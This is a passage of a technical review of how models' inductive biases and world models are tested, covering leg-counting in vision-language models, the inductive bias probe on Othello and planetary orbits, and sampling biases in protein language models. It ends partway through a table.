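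Vo and colleagues examined how LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, processes images of mammals with an extra leg. A probe on the output of its image-processing part distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than chance, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. This suggests that the information was lost or overridden after image processing. However, the complete model was also only 65.52% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, where chance is 50% and rectangles have no usual number that could bias the answer. Its failure on animals was therefore probably due in part to poor counting.

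An experiment with o4-mini supports the same conclusion. Without help, the model counted the legs correctly for 0.18% of the altered animals. Vo and colleagues then showed it a four-legged and a five-legged example with verified labels, and added a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the animal's usual number of legs fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose to only 8.30%. In almost four cases out of five, the model gave neither the usual number nor the correct one. With the same help, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy, although the hint would have made five a good guess for any mammal.

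*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful control. It puts worked examples in the prompt, such as pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the correct leg counts, then asks about a different animal. The examples make it clear that the model should report what is visible. If the errors disappear, the model must already have had the visual skill, since its weights haven't changed, but if they persist, it may lack that skill.

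Wang and colleagues balanced the answers in the examples so that a model couldn't gain by copying the most frequent one. They mixed altered and normal pictures where possible, and used the same image generator for both, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from traces of editing. The tasks covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. Each task also had a simple version with abstract pictures and no familiar answer. Models did well on these without any examples, which is direct evidence that they had the basic skills.

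Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. Wang and colleagues argue that examples which only taught the answer format would have helped equally with both. Their argument is weakened by the fact that accuracy on normal pictures was already close to its maximum. Even so, the models could correct many of their errors on altered pictures without retraining, so inability can't explain those errors.

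The counting results suggest that both explanations are partly right. With examples, the two larger models improved by about 30 points on altered animals but lost 6 or 7 points on normal ones. Recalling the usual number always gives the right answer for a normal animal, so scores on those would drop if the examples led the models to count instead and they weren't very good at it.

The control is less informative when examples don't help. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less from the examples, and their improvement was not concentrated on the altered pictures. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling the labels in the examples made little difference to small models, which suggests these models hardly used the examples' content. An auditor who saw no improvement in such a model couldn't tell whether it was unable to count the legs or unable to learn from the examples.

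## Tests of what a model learns from a few examples

In the leg-counting experiments, worked examples showed the model which task to do. A researcher can also choose a few examples that fit many rules equally well. The rule the model then applies to new cases reveals its inductive bias.

The researcher can put the examples in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Either way, the candidate rules must disagree on the new cases.

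### Examples that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with prompts that each contained 16 labelled texts. In one prompt, the texts with label 1 were positive reviews of movies and the texts with label 0 were negative reviews of restaurants, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. The model then had to label reviews for which the two rules give different answers, such as positive reviews of restaurants. Each rule's score is the share of these test texts that the model labels as the rule would. The two scores add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the model has no preference between the rules.

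Both versions usually relied on sentiment rather than topic, length, punctuation or whether a particular word appeared. Neither showed a clear bias between a comment's toxicity and features such as the gender it mentioned. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as answering a question about a passage, the original version tended to use shallow features like the number of shared words, while the instruction-trained version, text-davinci-002, tended to use the rule based on meaning.

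These biases were hard to override. On average, text-davinci-002 followed the less conventional rule 30.5% of the time. An instruction naming this rule raised the figure to 54.7%, and an explanation attached to each example raised it to 64.3%. The same kind of instruction made the original version slightly less likely to follow the rule. Even when some examples showed that the labels depended on punctuation, text-davinci-002 still labeled reviews by sentiment. Both models are now long out of date, but later researchers have kept the test's design.

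### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests whether a model's generalisations depend on the underlying state, whatever particular rule they follow. Comparing two rules can't show whether a model has learned a world model, because many different rules can depend on the same state. For instance, the force on a planet and its speed are different quantities, but both depend on the state of the solar system.

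The simplest example is a row of five positions, called a lattice. An agent starts at position 1 and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay. The input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the agent's current position. The lists "R R" (positions 1, 2, 3) and "R L R R" (positions 1, 2, 1, 2, 3) both end at position 3. A model that extrapolates from the agent's position should therefore give them the same label in any new task that depends on position.

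To run the probe, the researcher gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the pretrained model on 100 lists of moves, each paired with the label of its final position. The fine-tuned model then labels lists it hasn't seen. Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 random datasets, starting from the same pretrained model each time. They measured whether the predictions were consistent with some rule about states, rather than whether they were accurate, because a small dataset may not determine the label of some states.

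Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The inductive bias towards respecting state, R-IB, is the probability that two inputs with the same state receive the same prediction:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}_{X_i, X_j, D}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big]$$

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, D-IB, is the probability that two inputs with different states receive different predictions:

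$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X_i, X_j, D}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big]$$

A model's R-IB falls if it labels "R R" as 1 and "R L R R" as 0, because both sequences end at the same position. A model that labels everything as 1 has a perfect R-IB, but its D-IB is zero because it gives every position the same label.

The published scores are not these raw probabilities. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores, and the caption of their results table defines 1 as perfect and 0 as equivalent to an uninformative model. (One sentence in their appendix gives the endpoints the other way round, but it also says that larger values mean a stronger bias towards the state, which agrees with the caption.)

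The simplest rescaling with these endpoints would double both raw scores, then subtract 1 from the doubled R-IB. A published R-IB of 0.48 would then mean that the model's predictions matched for about 74% of same-state pairs, compared with 50% for coin flips. Coin-flip answers would score 0 on R-IB but 1 on D-IB, so a high D-IB means little on its own.

### Lattice and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on five kinds of network that they had trained to predict the next move, either on the lattice or in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. One of the five is a transformer, which looks back over all earlier moves. The other four carry a running summary from one move to the next. After pretraining, the networks' top prediction was always a legal move on the lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues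 also fine-tuned untrained copies with random weights.

| Network | Pretrained | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | No | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN | Yes | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
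| Mamba | No | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba | Yes | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, pretraining made every network more consistent about lists that lead to the same position. The transformer still scored lowest among the pretrained networks, perhaps because a running summary is a natural way to track a position. All the networks did better on lattices with fewer positions.

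In Othello, pretraining lowered every network's D-IB, making the networks more likely to treat different boards alike. It raised R-IB for four of the networks and left the transformer's almost unchanged. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks play legal moves but do not use the board as the basis for learning new tasks.

The Othello scores measure only how the networks treat the early stages of closely related games. In randomly chosen games, two move lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by recognising reordered lists. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that all lead to one board, along with the shorter sequences within them.

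The probe's scores also don't predict performance on new tasks as well as the paper claims. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned all ten networks to answer three questions about the board, such as which colour has more tiles. They compared the results with a summary score, R-IB divided by (1 − D-IB), and concluded that networks with better scores learn such tasks better. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published tables gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher summary scores tended to be less accurate.

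Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, whose near-random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.99 and by far the highest summary score. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at between about 0.5 and 0.8 depending on the task. But pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on the question about tile colour from 75% to 96% without improving either of its probe scores, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe doesn't measure.

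### Grouping states by the next legal move

If the networks don't generalise from the board, they might generalise from whatever information pretraining required. Predicting a legal move requires only the set of legal moves, and different boards can have the same set. On the lattice, an agent at position 2, 3 or 4 can make any move, so a network could predict legal moves perfectly without distinguishing those positions.

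Vafa and colleagues tested this by splitting D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. On the lattice, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All five networks scored higher on pairs with different legal moves in both games, and the difference was statistically significant.

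They also fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some tiles wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to work out which next moves were legal.

The networks only tended to group boards this way, and still distinguished many with identical legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more tiles in common, so general similarity could explain part of the difference.

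*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why training would produce such a pattern. When a network learns to predict a move, the error on that move directly trains it to represent the squares that determine which moves are legal. Squares that don't affect the next move get no such direct training, but they can matter several moves later, and the errors on later moves also change how the network processes the current one. The network also uses the same weights at every point in the game, so it applies what it learns about a square at one point to all the others.

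Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello transformer and used probes to read each square's state from the network's activations. The probes were more accurate for squares that affected the next legal moves. Rofin and colleagues then retrained the network with the same random seed and data, and measured how much each of three sources of training signal contributed to its representation of the squares. For squares irrelevant to the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. The network therefore learns about these squares, but less reliably. This fits the results of the inductive bias probe, although the two methods measure different things.

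Vafa and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence that networks rely on heuristics, meaning rules that work for the training task without representing the state behind it. They cite two studies of models' internal computations that reached a similar view. A group led by jylin04 (2024) described a transformer trained on Othello as having learned a "bag of heuristics", and Nikankin and colleagues used the same phrase in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) to describe how language models do arithmetic.

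The inductive bias probe supports this view only indirectly. A low score shows that a network doesn't generalise from the proposed states, but not what it generalises from instead. The researcher must then propose and test an alternative, such as grouping by legal moves, and has no general vocabulary to help with the search. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers have no precise way to describe how the inductive biases of two architectures differ, other than testing both.

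### Planetary orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun, and his laws also applied to problems beyond orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would generalise to other problems as Newton's laws did.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its input was the coordinates of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and its task was to predict the next coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't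 moved.

For the inductive bias probe, they fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planet's relative position, relative velocity and the masses. These outputs are continuous numbers, so two predictions will rarely be exactly equal. The probe instead measures how close the predictions for two inputs are, averaged over the datasets:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

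Vafa and colleagues calculated the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. A network that generalises from the state should make similar predictions for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle does. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They then tested the network's force predictions directly. After they fine-tuned it on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across about 10,000 single-planet systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. In the table, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

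| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Network, sample 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Network, sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Network, sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Network, sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Network, sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

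None of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples are different sets of 1,000 points from the same test data. The search always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no simple law.

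The test might also seem unfair, because a planet orbiting a much heavier sun moves in almost the same way whatever its own mass. The network therefore couldn't work out the planet's mass from the orbit, whereas the oracle was given it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left distance as the only quantity that varies within a system. They also pretrained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, so that both move noticeably. The resulting formula was $m_1/e^r$, which is simpler but still wrong.

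### The same test on general-purpose models

Unlike a network trained only on coordinates, commercial language models were trained on many physics textbooks. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues report tests of three such models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt, which listed 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the planet as orbiting a sun but labeled the force only as an "outcome".

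A model that recognised the outcome as a gravitational force could have solved the problem with one multiplication and one division. In the prompt that Vafa and colleagues print, the outcome is about 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun there is about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law, this product is the same at every point of the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or about 0.0000323.

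Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from them. All three models could have stated the law if asked, so this looks like another gap between stated and working assumptions. But the test covered only five solar systems, and it required 450 numbers in a single answer, which a model might have filled in without calculating each one. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

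### How the network's design changes the result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits to three choices in the setup. It argues that a transformer can learn Newtonian forces if its design includes a few general assumptions about space and time.

Vafa and colleagues first chose how to represent positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and making each bin a separate token. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

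Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They used a linear regression to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding, which gave an R² of about 0.86. The embeddings roughly preserved the order of the bins, but a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. They argue that a network that represents space this poorly can't reliably calculate distances, which Newton's law depends on.

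Smaller experiments on waves in one dimension showed how the map depends on the number of bins, $V$, and the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15} \, V^{1.33}$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Extra data helped less with very large datasets, and longer embeddings hardly helped. Using fewer bins helped most, although bins that are too wide make the predictions imprecise.

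The poor map may not fully explain the failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store positions in a nonlinear form, which a linear regression would miss. They also looked only at the embeddings, and later layers could have reconstructed a better map. Some part of the network must have handled positions accurately, since it predicted them almost perfectly.

Instead of using bins, one can give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to accumulating errors. When a network generates an orbit step by step, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so small mistakes grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong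 inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates made more accurate predictions than networks with bins at every training set size.

These networks still didn't learn Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, probes of their activations recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian world model, because the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve.

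The third choice was the context length, or how many past positions the network can use. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on its last two, at least when the time step is short. With a time step $\Delta t$ and a sun of gravitational strength $GM$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2 \, GM \, \frac{\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}$$

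The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues therefore limited the network's context to two positions. Probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. At context lengths between 2 and 100, the networks changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

### What remains of the original conclusion

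The reply shows that the orbit result can't be generalized to all transformers that learn from sequences. A network's tokenisation and context length affect what it learns about forces, so one network's failure is weak evidence about a network with a different design.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network on examples of the force and examined its predictions, whereas Liu and colleagues used linear probes on activations and never repeated the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues say the earlier study found that the network's internal representations don't encode the law of gravitation, but that study tested how the network generalised. The new network with the short context evidently encodes the force, but it is still unknown whether it would pass the original test by generalising from a few examples of forces to new solar systems.

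The new experiment is also easier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one time interval where Vafa and colleagues used two. Every sun in the new orbit data has the same gravitational strength, while the original simulations included suns from half to five times the mass of ours. If the sun's mass can vary, two positions aren't enough to predict the next one, because a planet at the same place and speed will curve more sharply around a heavier sun. The network would need at least a third position to estimate the mass, and nobody has shown that it would still learn forces then.

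The new experiments strengthen one part of Vafa and colleagues' conclusion, that accurate predictions don't imply a Newtonian world model. The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian network, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would pick a long-context, Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network only because they already knew how many past positions Newton's laws require, which they wouldn't have known in a domain whose laws were undiscovered.

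The argument about bins doesn't affect the lattice and Othello results, since moves in a game are already discrete. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a different context length would change these results. A context of two moves would be no use in Othello, where the board depends on the whole game.

### Whether fine-tuning distorts the result

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes a more basic objection, which would apply to any test that changes a model's weights. It argues that a network may learn the physics of a system in pretraining and then lose it during fine-tuning, so the test damages the knowledge it is supposed to detect. The paper proposes keeping the weights fixed and fitting a linear readout to the network's activations. In simulations of turbulent gas, this method recovered a known relation between energy and pressure, $E \approx 1.5P$.

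The paper also reports the opposite error. On a simulated supernova, fine-tuning the last layer and using nonlinear probes both gave high accuracy even though pretraining had failed. A flexible method can learn the answer from the test's own examples, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the network learned it in pretraining.

How much this objection matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a hospital plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, the relevant test includes fine-tuning, because the hospital can't use knowledge that doesn't survive it. If the hospital plans to use the model unchanged, a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge beforehand.

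Vafa and colleagues report one check relevant to the objection, in which they varied the amount of fine-tuning on Othello from 10 to 500 steps, always with 100 examples. The transformer's R-IB fell from 0.78 to 0.70 over the first 100 steps and then stayed about the same, while its D-IB rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63. If fine-tuning were gradually destroying a good model of the board, both scores should be much better after 10 steps than after 500. The damage could still occur within the first few steps, and they didn't report this check for the orbits.

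The number of examples made a much larger difference. As it rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The network gave most boards the same label when it had few examples, but with many it gave different labels more often, even to lists of moves that lead to the same board. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both had the same number of examples.

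## How training data puts assumptions into a model

Finding an assumption in a model doesn't show where it came from. The American defaults that Wang and Suresh found would look the same whether they came from the pretraining text, the raters or a hidden instruction.

To isolate the effect of the data, a researcher has to train several copies of a network that differ only in training data. Liu and colleagues did the equivalent for tokenisation and context length with their orbit networks. Pretraining a commercial chatbot several times would be extremely expensive, so researchers usually run such experiments on small models.

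### How much text a preference takes

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, on different amounts of text. They trained three versions each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public model, RoBERTa-base, whose training data they estimate at 30 billion words.

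They then fine-tuned each model to label sentences, using examples that fit two rules at once, much like the prompts of Si and colleagues. In one task, every sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and the word "the" before the word "a". Sentences with label 0 had neither property. In the test sentences, the grammar rule and the word-order rule led to opposite labels.

Searching for "-ing" isn't enough to apply the grammatical rule, because the "-ing" verb must be the main verb. "Cats who eat mice are purring" satisfies the rule, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" doesn't, because its "-ing" verb is in a relative clause. Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical properties with one of five surface properties, such as sentence length or the use of capital letters.

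A model can't prefer a grammatical property it can't detect, so Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on each property alone to check that they could detect it. Most models passed, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned two of the four grammatical properties poorly. The researchers left out the results of models that failed.

When both rules fit, even the models that passed usually followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

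To measure how strong these preferences were, Warstadt and colleagues replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of clarifying sentences at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
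| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partway through the change with none |

More training text changed the models' inductive bias long after most of them could detect the grammar. An auditor who knew only that the model trained on 100 million words can find the main verb would be wrong to expect it to base its generalisations on main verbs.

The last step in the table is harder to interpret than the others because RoBERTa-base's training data differed in kind as well as quantity. It included news and other web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. The size of the preference also depended on the pair of rules. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples, but they strongly preferred rules about capital letters.

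These models are small and old. The GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested in 2023 usually relied on sentiment rather than length or punctuation. This fits the trend, but the GPT-3 models differ from RoBERTa in too many ways to confirm that the amount of text was the reason.

### Pretraining on artificial languages

Training data can change how a model learns a domain even if it contains no facts about that domain. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) pretrained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial languages made of 500 meaningless tokens. They then trained each network on Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese or Basque and measured how well it had learned the language.

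| Artificial language | Rule | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Every opening token has a matching closing token, and only the most recently opened pair may close | ( [ ] ) |
| Crossing | Every opening token has a matching closing token, but pairs may overlap | ( [ ) ] |
| Repeating | Ten random tokens, then the same ten again | a b c a b c (shortened) |
| Random | None | c a a b |

The nested language imitates how human languages put clauses inside clauses, as in "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired". Some linguists consider the ability to nest clauses the crucial bias behind human language learning. Links in the crossing language overlap, as they also do in human languages, for example between the nouns and verbs of some Swiss German sentences. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky gave both languages the same distribution of distances between matching tokens, so longer links can't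 explain a difference between them.

The crossing language helped most, followed by the nested, repeating and random languages. This order was the same in English, Japanese and Basque. A second experiment measured the benefit of crossing pairs by adding a few to the nested language and comparing perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain about the next one. When 1% of the opening tokens followed the crossing rule, perplexity after training on Wikipedia fell by an average of 5 points, and when 10% did, it fell by 9.

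None of the 500 tokens corresponded to a word, and the networks had to learn a new vocabulary from Wikipedia. Pretraining can't have given them a default about English or Basque, so what carried over must have been more general, such as a tendency to link distant tokens. When the pretraining tokens were random, networks learned human languages better if a few tokens had been very common and most rare, as words are, than if all had been equally common. Adding word-like frequencies to the structured languages gave mixed results.

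Perplexity averages over a whole text, so it doesn't show which aspects of language became easier to learn. The published confidence intervals cover repeated training on Wikipedia but not repeated pretraining, so they leave out chance variation between pretraining runs. The Wikipedia texts contained at most 129 million tokens, and this kind of head start might matter less to a model that later trains on far more text.

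### Species that fill the databases

Protein language models show how uneven data can put an assumption about content into a model. Biologists write a protein, a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. The models learn from databases of these strings, often by predicting hidden letters, and give any new string a likelihood. Designers often use this likelihood to estimate fitness, meaning how well the protein works, for example how stable it is or how tightly it binds its target.

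Protein databases sample life very unevenly. They grew without any plan for covering the diversity of proteins (Arcadia Science, 2024). They contain a disproportionate number of sequences from humans, disease-causing microbes and the organisms that laboratories study most, according to *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, a review of the field.

*Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) found that these models assign systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, whatever the protein. Ding and Steinhardt traced this largely to species' unequal shares of protein sequence databases. According to a Valence Labs summary of the paper, species identity explained 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

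A simplified example shows how a species' share can affect the score. For models that predict hidden letters, the usual score of a protein $x$ with $L$ amino acids adds up the log-probability of each one given all the others:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid \text{the rest of } x)$$

Suppose an enzyme has a common version and a version from a rare heat-loving microbe, and the two differ at ten positions. At each position, 90% of the sequences in the database have the common amino acid and 10% have the rare one. If the model learned only these proportions, the common version would score higher by $10 \times \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 22$, which makes it about 3.5 billion times as likely. This difference does not depend on which version works better. A real model also uses the surrounding amino acids, which give clues to the species, so its bias could be much smaller.

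The bias matters when a designer changes a protein step by step and keeps the changes that raise its likelihood. If the designer starts from the heat-loving microbe's enzyme, the most likely changes would turn it into the common version and could remove the features that keep it stable in heat. Ding and Steinhardt found that the bias can harm attempts to make proteins more heat-resistant. It may matter less to someone designing a protein for use in humans, mice or *E. coli*, which the databases cover well.

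### What more data does

Adding sequences doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the additions are uneven too. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models trained the same way, each on a different year's version of the same protein database, from 2011 to 2024. It checked the models' likelihoods against laboratory fitness measurements for 213 sets of mutated proteins.

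The match got worse between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences in that time. Even in the best year, the average correlation was only 0.38. Proteins with many known relatives tended to benefit from the later databases, while those with few showed weaker or declining trends. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6.

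Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models remain sensitive to which sequences the database gains or loses. But there was only one model per year, so some of the variation between years may be due to chance in training.

Using a larger model may not correct for biased training data. *From Likelihood to Fitness* warns that sampling biases distort likelihoods more as a model's capacity increases. It proposes averaging a model's scores over related sequences that face similar evolutionary pressures, which requires no retraining. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) studied viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data. In the models' internal representations, these proteins lie between well-modelled cellular proteins and random sequences. Larger models reduced this separation, but more for some viral families than for others.

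### Repeated sequences

A high likelihood can also come from the input itself. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) noticed that many of the proteins with the highest likelihoods under ESM2, a widely used transformer, contained repeated stretches. So they took 1,000 pieces of natural proteins and joined each to a copy of itself. ESM2's pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity calculated by hiding one amino acid at a time, dropped to about 1, the value for complete certainty. The same happened with random strings of amino acids, which no organism produces.

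The model was looking up each hidden amino acid in the other copy. Given a single copy of one protein, ESM2 predicted a large, water-repelling amino acid at position 13, which is consistent with the true one, tryptophan. With a second copy present, it predicted tryptophan confidently. The prediction became uncertain again when Kantroo and colleagues hid position 13 in the second copy too, but not when they hid a different position there. They then replaced the tryptophan in the second copy with lysine, a charged amino acid that suits the position badly, and ESM2 predicted lysine with near certainty.

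This is the reverse of the five-legged dog example, because the input overrides what the model learned in training, even when the learned expectation is more reliable. A protein designer can therefore see a repetitive, useless protein score higher than a working one.

A model's tendency to look for repeats could come from the training data, the architecture or both. Experiments on RNA models suggest that the data plays a part. RNA often folds into a hairpin, in which one stretch of the molecule pairs with a later one. The later stretch is the "reversed complement" of the earlier one, meaning that its letters run backwards and each is swapped for its pairing partner. When Kantroo and colleagues added the reversed complement to a random sequence, the larger of two RNA models predicted the letters with certainty. Adding a copy that was only reversed, or that only had its letters swapped, had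 no such effect. Of the three kinds of copy, only the reversed complement is common in natural RNA.

But architecture also matters. The predictions of CARP, a protein model built from convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring positions, became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. Those of LC-PLM, which uses an architecture related to Mamba, never became completely certain. Kantroo and colleagues do not determine the cause. Doing so would require training the same architecture on data with and without repeats.

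### An antibody model and its ancestral sequences

Databases of antibodies, which are immune system proteins, are uneven for a biological reason. The body builds each antibody from a pool of a few hundred inherited gene fragments, called germline segments, then mutates the result. Most mutations fall in the three regions that touch the target, while the rest of the sequence, the framework, stays close to the germline version. A model can therefore predict hidden amino acids well by filling in the germline version. It would then give low likelihoods to the mutations that make an antibody bind.

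The developers of AbLang2, an antibody language model, tried to remove this germline bias. McCarter, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue in *How to make the most of your masked language model* (2026) that the model still memorised germline frameworks. They tested it on five antibodies and on biologists' reconstructions of the unmutated ancestors of two of them. They compared it with Sapiens, another antibody model, and ESM2, which was trained on proteins in general.

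In the table, "perplexity" is pseudo-perplexity, and "drop" measures how sharply the likelihood falls, on average, when one amino acid changes.

| Sequence | AbLang2 perplexity | AbLang2 drop | Sapiens perplexity | Sapiens drop | ESM2 perplexity | ESM2 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mab114 | 1.95 | 1,142 | 2.11 | 71 | 3.97 | 75 |
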